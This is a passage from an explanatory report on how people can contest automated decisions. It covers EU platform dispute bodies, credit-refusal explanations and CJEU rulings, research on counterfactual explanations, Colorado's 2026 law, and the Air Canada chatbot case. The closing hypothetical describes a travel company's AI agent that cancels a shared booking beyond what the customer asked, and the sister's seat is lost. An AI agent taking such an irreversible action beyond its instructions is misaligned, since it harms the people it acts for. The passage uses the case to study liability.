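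The DSA allows dispute bodies to charge users a small fee, but the bodies compete for users and none now charges one. Sullivan and colleagues argue that this rewards the number of disputes over their quality. It could also tempt a body to favour users, who choose where to take their disputes, although the Appeals Centre's 35% overturn rate for suspensions is some evidence against that. A refundable fee would discourage weak disputes, but also some good ones from people who are short of money or unsure of winning. Hungary abolished its fee of about €10 in March 2026, calling it a barrier to access.

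### How often platforms follow the decisions

User Rights has the best figures on this, for 2025. Eder and colleagues report that 64.9% of its cases ended as the body recommended, with rates close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta's platforms. These figures include cases the platform won, where it had nothing to change, and cases where it conceded early.

Users care more about whether their post is restored or the content they reported is removed. That happened in 69% of cases against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and fewer than 7% against Meta. The difference between TikTok and Meta suggests that platforms can follow these decisions at scale, though it may also reflect different kinds of dispute and how often each company sent evidence.

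Appeals Centre Europe cannot give a comparable rate because platforms do not consistently tell it what they did after its decisions. In more than 1,000 disputes brought by three organisations that monitor hate speech, the Centre reviewed posts that platforms had left up and overturned 68% of the platforms' decisions. It knew of only a handful of cases in which a platform then acted. Meta did restore a Czech photographer's nude photo, similar to the one in the invented entry, about three months after the photographer disputed its removal.

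Hughes (2026), who runs the Appeals Centre, argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that decisions can matter without being binding, because together they expose recurring mistakes and because the DSA lists carrying them out among the ways very large platforms can reduce systemic risks. But publishing a pattern of mistakes does not restore anyone's account, and default decisions add little to that pattern because they contain no finding about what the platform got wrong.

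The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which outside researchers completed in November 2026, lists information exchange and the carrying out of decisions among five problem areas. The Commission is now evaluating the whole DSA, including internal complaints and external disputes, and aims to finish by November 2027, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*.

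### Sending the evidence along with the dispute

A platform can write one explanation for each rule and send it millions of times, but an external reviewer needs to see the particular post. Under the DSA, the reviewer has to request it weeks or months later from the platform whose decision is in dispute. The dispute bodies want platforms to send a standard package for each type of case without being asked. It would always include the original content, the time, an identifier and the grounds for the decision, plus any context the user saw, such as the video under which a comment appeared.

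A deployer could go further and assemble the package when it makes the decision. In the leaking washing machine example, the insurer could save the neighbour's photographs, the policy document the agent opened and the refusal, and give her a link she can pass to any reviewer. The reviewer could then check the refusal without asking the insurer for anything. Some material, such as other people's personal data or details that would help fraudsters, would need tighter control, but the insurer could show it only to the reviewer.

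The insurer should also agree in advance on what happens if the package is missing. Deciding for the neighbour by default is reasonable, since she cannot produce the insurer's files herself, but it helps her only if the insurer has bound itself to pay. Automatically restoring a suspected scammer's account could hurt other people. The rules could instead require the platform to produce the evidence within a few more days, restore the account with restrictions, or show the reviewer a specific reason for keeping it closed.

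## Credit refusals: whether an explanation shows that a decision was wrong

A loan applicant may not know what data a lender used to refuse her, because much of it often comes from a credit agency she has never dealt with. Someone whose post a platform removes, by contrast, usually remembers what she posted. European law entitles the applicant to an explanation of how software judged her, and American law to the main reasons for the refusal. Both can help, but even an accurate explanation can fail to reveal a serious mistake.

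### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, found that she was not creditworthy enough. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it. The company went to court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect.

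The company lost the case in October 2019. It had told the woman that it gave certain social and demographic data about her equal weight, which did not explain how it had reached her score. The information it sent her also suggested that her credit was very good, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal. When she asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city decided that the company had done enough, although the company had sent her nothing new.

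She sued again, and the new court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. This included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, what the GDPR required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. It must let the person understand which of her data the company used,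 and the company must provide it even if its system is complicated.

The word "actually" means that if the company gave the operator a different assessment from the one it showed the woman, it must explain how it reached the one that led the operator to refuse her a contract. The CJEU based this duty on the right to contest automated decisions. But it did not adopt the expert's list, and a person given a plausible but false explanation may still need a regulator or a court to check it.

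### When the score is the decision

Dun & Bradstreet supplied the assessment, but the operator that relied on it refused the phone contract. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU considered whether a company in that position has made an automated decision. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her her score and outlined its methods, but would not disclose the factors it used or their weights. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

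The German court hearing her case saw that this could leave her unable to get an explanation from either SCHUFA or the lender. SCHUFA would not have to explain the decision because it had not made one, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. In passages quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". Treating the score as only a preparatory step could have let companies get around Article 22.

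The ruling probably makes token human review less useful to companies. In the Dutch cases about Uber and Ola, the right to information about a system's logic depended on whether a machine had decided alone. After *OQ*, a credit score could count as an automated decision even if a bank clerk signed every refusal, provided the bank nearly always followed the score. The ruling is harder to apply when a score is one influence among several, because "draws strongly" sets no clear threshold.

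### Turning a score into reasons

American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The lender must state its principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It may not simply say that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

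The duty comes from the Act, so only Congress can abolish it. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, proposed narrowing its rules on discrimination without changing its rules on notices.

The reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored. The lender can choose them by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who just passed. It need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and according to the official commentary on the regulation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

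Suppose a lender's pass mark is 620 and an applicant scores 590:

| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants who scored 620 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 120 | 140 | −20 |
| Length of credit history | 95 | 110 | −15 |
| Recent applications for credit | 85 | 90 | −5 |
| Income and employment | 110 | 100 | +10 |
| **Total** | **590** | **620** | **−30** |

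The lender's notice therefore gives three reasons: the share of her credit limits in use, the length of her credit history and her recent applications for credit.

The lender could also offer a counterfactual explanation, which describes the smallest change that would have led to approval. The applicant is using 70% of her credit limits. If she had been using 50%, she would have earned 30 more points and passed. The CJEU suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a national court could find this kind of explanation clear enough.

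But the applicant's file contains a mistake. Another woman with the same name defaulted on a loan, and the credit agency recorded the default against the applicant. This lowered her score by 40 points. Without the mistake, she would have had 220 points for payment history and 630 in total, and the lender would have approved her.

Both explanations are accurate, since she does use 70% of her limits and would have passed at 50%. The reasons leave out the default because the rest of her payment record is so good that she still matched the average. The counterfactual leaves it out because the lender's software includes only changes an applicant could make, and nobody can undo a past default.

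The commentary also allows the lender to compare her with the average for all applicants, which might have given her a clue. If that average is 210 for payment history, she falls 30 points short, and payment history becomes the first reason on her notice. She might then check her file, or she might assume the problem was a phone bill she once paid late. She would learn much more from the date of the default and the name of the creditor.

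She can get those details from her credit report. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that refuses credit based on a report to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy, and can dispute anything inaccurate. The report is her best chance of finding the mistake, but someone who has just read that her card balances are too high has little reason to check it for another person's loan.

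### Changing yourself or changing the decision

If the applicant follows the counterfactual explanation, she will pay down her cards, apply again and score exactly 620. This is recourse, which means changing something about yourself to get a different result next time. It is useful to people whom the lender was right to refuse. But she will have had to wait and find money because of someone else's default, which will still be in her file for the next lender to see. To contest the refusal, she would have to show the lender that the default is not hers and ask it to correct its original decision.

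*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines this difference formally. Let x be the true facts about an applicant and x̃ the facts in the lender's file. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with facts x will repay, p̂ the model's estimate, and τ the minimum probability the lender will accept.

- The lender's actual decision is to approve if p̂(x̃) > τ.
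- The "epistemically correct" decision is to approve if p(x) > τ.
- The "normatively correct" decision is to approve if this particular person would in fact repay.

A decision is epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct decision, and normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct one. If the scorecard is otherwise sound, the refusal in the example is epistemically contestable, because the applicant's true facts earn 630 points. The refusal could still be normatively correct if she later lost her job and could not repay.

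These definitions accept the lender's aims and its choice of τ. An applicant can therefore use them in a negotiation to tell the lender that it has failed by its own standard, but they do not help someone who objects that the standard itself is unfair.

### Why an odd explanation may prove little

A counterfactual explanation can look like strong evidence of a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 German credit records and found that it refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. The refusal looks wrong because asking for more money should not make someone a safer borrower.

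If the model approves one application and refuses another that is similar enough to deserve the same answer, one of the decisions must be wrong, but it may be the approval. In an example adapted from the paper, the lender requires a 50% chance of repayment. The applicant's true chance is 20%, the model estimates 40%, and the lender rightly refuses her. A very similar applicant has a true chance of 26%, but the model estimates 52% and the lender approves him. The refused applicant has found a real error in the model, but correcting it would not get her the loan.

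Freiesleben and colleagues prove that counterfactual explanations can show only that this kind of error exists "somewhere" near the applicant's case, even when her intuition about similar applications is right. They find similar limits for two other popular techniques, Anchors and LIME. Anchors looks for a few facts that almost always lead to the same decision in similar cases. LIME estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the model's output for similar people. A strange LIME result may show only that the model got a probability wrong without changing anyone's decision.

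The German example shows that such oddities can occur, but not that they are common in real lending. The model was a decision tree that the researchers deliberately let grow without limit, and it was right in 68% of test cases. Since 700 of the 1,000 people in the data were good credit risks, approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time.

### Evidence that could change the result

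According to Freiesleben and colleagues, three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision. One is proof that the lender used incorrect data, such as a public record that belongs to someone else with the same name. If the correct data would produce a different result, a lender that trusts its model has to accept that result. In the scorecard example, the lender removes the default, recalculates the score as 630 and approves the loan, without anyone needing to explain the scorecard.

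Another kind is disagreement between equally good models. Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, so a lender could easily have ended up with a different model that predicts just as well. Suppose it trains 100 such models, of which 60 refuse the applicant and 40 approve her. If she should get the loan, 60 are wrong, and if she should not, 40 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her:

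chance of error ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

This shows that the lender could have reached the opposite decision without using a worse model, which is a good reason for a person to review the case. The refusal may still be correct, because the 60 models may be right. The comparison also assumes that the data are correct. If all 100 models received the same false record of a default, they might all refuse the applicant, and their agreement would make a bad decision look reliable.

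The last kind is relevant evidence that the model never considered. If software flags a student's work as cheating, for example, she might show her professor handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The paper proves that, on average, the best possible predictions from more evidence lead to no more wrong decisions than the best possible predictions from less. In practice, a lender rarely has a model that can weigh whatever an applicant sends, so a person has to judge it, and may judge it badly if hurried.

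To make such challenges possible, the paper recommends that decision makers show people the data used about them, tell them how far equally good models disagree, let them test a limited number of changes, and accept new evidence. It argues that the GDPR may already give people rights to all of this. The argument is strongest for the right to see the data. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU confirmed that people can check whether their data are correct, but it based that right on the opening sentence of Article 15(1), not on point (h), which covers the logic of automated decisions. Someone who suspects a mistake should therefore ask for a copy of her data as well as an explanation.

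### What explanations can still expose

Explanations look more useful if the aim is to get a decision reviewed, which takes less evidence than getting it reversed. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision maker revoke a decision. They require only enough evidence of a serious possibility of error to trigger a review. By that standard, the applicant who would have got the loan by asking for more money has a reasonable case for a review. This lower standard explains much of the difference between the two papers.

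Counterfactual explanations can be especially useful when a model relies on something it should not. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have got an interview if he were white, he has strong grounds for complaint without needing to understand the rest of the model.

An explanation is often only part of what someone needs to show that a decision was wrong. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs that required a personality test. It would have helped him to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. But he would also have had to show that his illness affected his result and had little to do with how well he could do the job.

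An explanation can also show that a pattern that is reasonable for most people does not fit one person. In an example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would have predicted otherwise if he were not vegan. The pattern is generally sensible because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so he has good reason to think the model is wrong about him.

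Explanations can also expose incorrect data, but this takes some luck. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her that she would have qualified with a ratio below a certain figure, and she knows that hers is already lower, she can spot the mistake. She can't spot it if the bank instead tells her that she needed a larger deposit. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank would do better to confirm its records with her directly.

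Many counterfactual explanations can be true of the same decision, and the decision maker chooses which one to give. A company that wants to avoid complaints could always mention income and never race. Testing one characteristic at a time can't rule out discrimination either, because a model might reject a woman of colour whom it would have accepted only if both her race and her gender were different. The number of combinations to test grows quickly, from three for two yes-or-no characteristics to 1,023 for ten.

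Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. The applicant in the scorecard example could ask what her score would be with a perfect payment record, and might wonder why it was so much higher than her actual score. But case workers cost money, and people who do not suspect a problem may ask about something else. Showing her the entries in her file would be cheaper and more likely to reveal the default.

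### Keeping the formula secret

Companies that sell scores have good reason to keep their methods private. A competitor could copy a published scorecard, and applicants could learn to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. Huang and Grote add that well-off people may be better at this, which could increase inequality. Someone who could ask unlimited questions might also reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people, so companies would have to limit the number of questions.

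Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The company may not refuse outright to explain. A country also may not decide the matter in advance, as Austria had done with a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

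Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the ruling in a separate case on 28 May 2025, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. The credit agency in that case had denied making automated decisions. It also claimed trade secrecy, but did not specify what was secret or submit it for the court to assess, despite repeated requests. The court ordered it to provide a proper explanation within four weeks. The complaint dated from December 2018, more than six years before the order.

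Confidential review works well for checking a formula, because a regulator can hire an expert to test whether the company applied it as described. But it is a poor way to find a false default, because a judge who sees the default in a sealed file has no reason to doubt it, while the applicant would know immediately that she had never borrowed from that lender. A company can often show her the entries in her own file and still protect its formula, since a list of her loans and payments reveals little about how the company weighs them.

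An insurer could do the same for the neighbour with the leaking ceiling. Before its agent refuses her claim, it could send her the facts the agent relied on, including the date it assigned to each photograph and the policy document it opened. If the agent had mistaken a photograph's upload date for the date she took it, she could correct the error, even if nobody knew whether the agent's account of its own reasoning was truthful.

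## Colorado's 2026 law: notice, reasons, correction and human review by statute

American lenders have to give reasons when they refuse someone credit, but no general federal law makes landlords, schools or employers do the same. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, is due to require something similar in seven areas of life for decisions made from 1 January 2027. If software helped to refuse someone, that person will be able to find out what data it used, correct mistakes and ask a human to reconsider.

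The new law replaces the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which lawmakers repealed before it took effect. The older act would have required risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reasonable care. The law firm Davis Polk says the new law omits all three and focuses on telling people about adverse outcomes.

A lawsuit could still delay the new law. The AI company xAI challenged the 2024 act in court in April 2026, and in May Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the case might hold up the new law too. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended. But on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the compliance deadline.

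The statute also leaves much of the detail to the state's attorney general, who must adopt rules by 1 January. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the process began with informal comments, followed by a first draft on 11 August and a revised draft on 6 October. The rules were still in draft at the public hearing on 26 October, about two months before the deadline. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups at the hearing complained about the tight schedule and possible conflicts with existing laws.

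### Whether the law covers a refused tenant

Suppose a woman applies to rent a flat in Denver from a letting company that uses an AI agent to handle applications. The agent checks her payslips, searches the county court's public records and finds that a former landlord filed to evict her in 2024. It does not open the later entry, which shows that he withdrew the case after finding a payment he had overlooked. The agent concludes that she is likely to fall behind on rent, refuses her and offers the flat to the next applicant.

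The law covers decisions about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential public services, so it covers this refusal. It could also have applied if the agent had offered her the flat but required a deposit she could not afford.

The software must also "materially influence" the decision. Its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. The law still applies if the agent recommends a refusal and an employee signs it. The letting company therefore cannot avoid the law by adding a token reviewer, as a company might try to do under Article 22 of the GDPR.

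The landlord might escape the law by having the agent do slightly less. The law exempts tools that a person uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. If the agent puts "eviction case filed in 2024" at the top of a summary and recommends nothing, a busy manager may still refuse the tenant because of the same mistake. A court might well decide that an agent does more than organise information if it chooses which records to open. But the tenant could not sue under this law to settle the question, because only the attorney general can enforce it.

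In August the attorney general's office asked the public to choose between two tests for deciding which tools the law regulates, according to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers. The October draft presumes that software materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision maker reviewed that output and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that this presumption confuses correlation with causation. It would apply even if a trained reviewer reached the same conclusion independently.

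The company can rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. The company, unlike the tenant, has the records of what its reviewer did, so it makes sense to require the company to produce them.

The Chamber also wants the rules to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as income thresholds. Robodebt was largely a tool of this kind, and it did enormous harm because the rule it applied was wrong.

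### The steps from refusal to review

Before using the agent, the letting company must tell applicants that software will play a part in its decisions. A prominent public notice, such as a link near the application form, is enough, so applicants may never read it.

Within 30 days of refusing her, the company must send her a plain-language description of the decision and of the software's role in it. It must also explain her rights and how she can find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

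She can then ask for her data. The statute entitles her only to instructions for requesting and correcting it, but the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would entitle her to every specific piece of personal data used in the decision. The company would have 45 days to respond, and another 45 days to complete a human review if she asked for one. If it used all the time allowed, she would get her answer 30 + 45 + 45 = 120 days after the refusal.

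The agent offered the flat to someone else on the first day. Under the August draft, the company must suspend an adverse outcome during correction or review "where possible", but another family may have moved in by the time the tenant learns why she was refused. A rule suited to renting would require the agent to send its reasons and wait a day or two before offering the flat to anyone else.

The right to correction may not help her much either. It covers data that are "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate", and the landlord did file a case in 2024. She would have to argue that the record is materially inaccurate because it omits the withdrawal. She cannot correct the agent's conclusion that she will fall behind on rent, because the statute excludes opinions, predictions and scores. If she does get the record corrected, the August draft lets her have the decision remade with the corrected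 data.

Human review is her best chance of getting the decision changed. The statute requires a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. The reviewer must consider the available, relevant primary evidence, must not default to the software's output, and must have enough information to understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output. These requirements are much stricter than those in California's SB 947, which lets a reviewer confirm a result using the same data that produced it.

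The company has to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft lists seven factors to weigh, including the harm to the person, whether it can be reversed, the cost of the review and the company's size. The company would have to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable. If the decision is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, the draft presumes that review is reasonable.

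In one of the draft's examples, that presumption applies to a low-income tenant whose lease a property company will not renew. The woman in Denver may still have a home and can apply for other flats, so the letting company could argue that the presumption does not protect her. It would still struggle to show that opening one court record is too burdensome. Its argument would be stronger if 80 refused applicants for a single flat each asked for a 15-minute review, which would take 20 hours in total.

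If the reviewer agrees with her, the company changes its decision. But the statute gives her no right to that flat, to compensation for losing it, or to the next one that becomes available.

### How specific the reasons must be

The statute requires a description of the decision and the software's role, but does not expressly require the reasons for refusing someone. The August draft would require a company to state its principal reasons specifically, not just cite its internal standards or policies. A company that relied on an inference or a score would have to disclose this and identify the data behind it.

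The draft allows fairly general reasons. In one example, it is enough to tell someone that the outcome was based on their "credit score and length of employment". The letting company could probably comply by telling the tenant that it had inferred from court records that she was likely to fall behind on rent. She would then know to look at court records, but if the company also gave the date and case number, she could see the mistake at once instead of waiting up to 45 days for her data.

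The draft is stricter about whether reasons are true. A company breaks the law if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons its software influenced a decision against someone. If the letting company cannot find out why its agent refuses people, it would have to stop using the agent for these decisions to comply.

The tenant could learn less if the letting company had refused her because of a screening agency's report than if the agent had searched the court records itself. Federal law would then require a notice naming the agency. Under the August draft, the company could send this notice in place of the Colorado description, provided it added details of the system and her rights. But the federal notice need not explain why the company refused her.

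Much of the Chamber's criticism concerns the data behind the reasons. The October draft would make companies name each source, such as a particular court or data broker, and would presume they know where their suppliers got the data. Crenshaw argues that the statute's reference to "types, categories, and sources" does not require this much detail. Tracing every source may also be impossible for companies with many suppliers, and disclosing the sources could expose trade secrets or help fraudsters.

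Those risks depend on which information is disclosed. Someone who collected enough scores might work out how a model calculates them, so the Chamber has a reasonable case for limiting disclosure of scores. Naming the county court reveals very little, and the tenant needs the name because "public records" would not tell them where to look. As a fallback, the Chamber proposes that companies name only their direct source for the data. That would be enough here, because the agent got the record directly from the court. If it had bought the record from a data broker, the tenant would learn only the broker's name and have to trace the record from there.

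Advocates want the rules to go further. EPIC, a privacy group that filed comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, called the draft a positive step but told the hearing that many of its provisions would let companies keep avoiding responsibility. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, argues in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that people must be able to identify the grounds for a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it. In the comment, Thornhill asks for reasons specific to each decision.

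### What reviewers must record

The statute requires companies to keep records for at least three years after a decision, but only the records reasonably necessary to show that they complied. It mentions version numbers and logs of changes to the system. These would show which version of the agent refused the tenant, but not which court entries it opened.

The August draft requires much more once a person reviews the decision. The company must record:

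- the reviewer's identity, authority and training;
- when the review took place;
- the primary evidence available to the reviewer, including anything the person sent;
- the reviewer's access to information about the system;
- whether the reviewer approved, changed or overrode the result, with a written justification.

The times could expose a reviewer who approved a long file in 90 seconds. But a reviewer may not have read all the evidence available to them. If a manager had the whole court record on screen and looked only at the first entry, the company's file would still appear complete. Thornhill asks for records of what reviewers actually considered, which is close to what the Amsterdam court found missing in Uber's case.

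Crenshaw objects that the October draft still requires more than the statute, which the Chamber reads as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. That reading omits much of the statutory definition, which also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the software. Nobody can check whether a reviewer met either requirement without a record of the review.

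The August draft requires less than the statute in one respect. In its example, a shop refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was too low and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. A reviewer who did this for the loan applicant with another woman's default on her file would miss the mistake, because the lender's scorecard had worked as designed.

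### One enforcer with a small budget

If the letting company ignores the tenant's request for review, she cannot sue it under this law, but she can complain to the attorney general. If the violation seems fixable, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix it before taking action. This requirement does not apply to knowing or repeated violations, and it expires in 2030.

The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the new work in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. According to Crenshaw, the department has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". One mishandled application is unlikely to qualify, but a pattern of complaints about the same company might.

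Letting everyone sue could expose companies to expensive lawsuits over small defects in their notices, and they might respond with long, defensive letters that help nobody. Lawmakers could have reduced this risk by limiting private claims to serious failures, such as refusing to conduct a review at all. The law leaves existing remedies in place, so the tenant could still sue if she had evidence that the decision to refuse her was discriminatory, but she may have no such evidence if the agent misreads court records for everyone.

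### California, the United Kingdom and the European Union

California's new privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. The United Kingdom replaced its version of GDPR Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. The new articles generally allow fully automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. The limits are tighter when it uses sensitive data such as health records.

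Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the act's main duties for high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it is debatable whether people can use it before those duties begin.

| | Colorado | California | UK Articles 22A to 22D | EU AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
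| **Trigger** | Software materially influences a decision in one of seven areas, and the outcome is adverse | Software makes a significant decision without real human involvement | A decision has legal or similarly significant effects and no meaningful human involvement | A decision based on a listed high-risk system has such effects, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
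| **Reasons owed** | A description of the decision and the software's role within 30 days; principal reasons under the draft rules | On request, how the software processed the person's data, what it produced and how the business used the result | Information about the decision | On request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| **Review owed** | Human review, if commercially reasonable | An opt-out, or a human appeal instead, with some exceptions | Human intervention, and a chance to respond and contest | None |
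| **Enforcement** | Attorney general only | State privacy agency and attorney general | Regulator and courts, including claims for compensation | National authorities, to which people can complain |

Only California lets people avoid the software beforehand. If the Denver letting company were in California, the tenant could ask it to assess her application by another process, unless the company instead let her appeal a refusal to a person with authority to overturn it. Zweifel-Keegan notes that California's rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue, whereas Colorado's law covers companies of any size and non-profit organisations.

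The Colorado tenant would also keep her rights if a manager had properly considered the agent's recommendation before refusing her. In California and the United Kingdom, the manager's involvement could take the decision outside their rules. But where the British rules apply, the company cannot refuse a review merely because it would be commercially unreasonable, and a tenant can go to court herself.

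Article 86 of the AI Act might not help her, because private renting is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A system that assesses a tenant's creditworthiness could still count as high-risk. Even if Article 86 covered her, she would get an explanation but no right to have the decision reconsidered.

### Rights attached to one decision

The best argument for Colorado's approach is that it lets a person who has been refused contest her own case. An impact assessment might correctly find that the letting agent works well on average, but that would not help the woman it refused because it missed that her eviction case had been withdrawn. The new law lets her obtain her data and show the missing court entry to someone who can change the result.

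But the law's exemptions deny those rights to many people who would need them. It excludes content moderation and technology used to prevent fraud. Its employment provisions cover only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, which would leave out most app-based drivers if they are independent contractors. Health insurers and many health-care providers are largely exempt because a federal privacy law already covers them.

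Colorado treats an insurer as complying with the new law if the insurer is subject to a separate state law on insurance algorithms, which is mainly about unfair discrimination. The state's insurance commissioner may write rules on notices, but does not have to. If the neighbour with the leaking ceiling had her claim refused, her insurer would therefore probably not owe her the human review that the letting company owes a tenant.

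Dropping the 2024 act's impact assessments also makes the law depend more on people complaining. If the agent misses that one applicant's court case was withdrawn, it may make the same mistake with every applicant who has a withdrawn case, and most of them will look for another flat rather than complain. A company that tested its agent on old court records might find the fault before refusing anyone. Under the new law, the company may learn of it only when the tenant asks for a review, and even if she wins, the law does not require the company to look for other people the agent refused for the same reason.

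## Air Canada's chatbot and later AI agents: who answers for what an agent does

Colorado's new rights would not help someone who loses money on a flight, because the law covers seven areas and air travel is not one of them. Airline passengers have to rely on older rules, such as a seller's duty to take reasonable care not to mislead customers. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger in British Columbia used that duty to hold Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's bad advice. But an AI agent can also take actions, such as cancelling a seat, and a passenger harmed by one may find it much harder to win a similar case.

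### What the chatbot told a grieving passenger

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply also linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the discount on 17 November.

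Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2023 an employee admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link to the correct policy.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

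Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 for tribunal fees, a total of C$812.02. The airline said it would comply, according to a newspaper report cited in Kiplinger's *Yes, Air Canada Must Pay A Partial Refund For Its Chatbot Error*.

Moffatt should have received C$10 more. The two tickets cost C$794.98 and C$845.38, a total of C$1,640.36, but Rivers added them up as C$1,630.36. Moffatt's calculation had used the right total, but Rivers changed it. Anyone can find the mistake because the decision sets out every figure.

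### Why Moffatt could bring the case

Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. The airline did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. It relied on contract terms but did not supply them, so Rivers rejected that defence. It also did not say what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers accepted the figure Moffatt remembered from a phone call, about C$380 each way. EU dispute bodies also decide for users when platforms send no evidence, but Moffatt, unlike those users, could enforce the decision through a court.

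It was also clear which company to blame, because Moffatt had bought Air Canada's tickets on its own website. This is less clear with newer travel bots. According to Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services* (2026), one company may develop the bot, another may run it, and others may supply the bookings and process the payments. The terms of use may also state that the bot is merely a tool and cannot bind any of them.

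Finally, the tribunal was cheap to use. It hears claims of up to C$5,000, according to the law firm Lerners, and it decided this one from written evidence. Moffatt had no lawyer. Even so, the fee was almost a fifth of the damages and the decision came 15 months after the first request for a refund, so few people would go to that trouble over C$60.

### A seat that someone else's agent cancels

Suppose Daniel has booked seats for himself and his sister Ruth on a Friday afternoon flight to a wedding. He booked through an online travel company, under one reference. On Thursday he asks the company's AI agent to get him there earlier. The agent finds one seat on the morning flight, buys it for Daniel and cancels the old booking. This also cancels Ruth's seat, which the airline sells within an hour.

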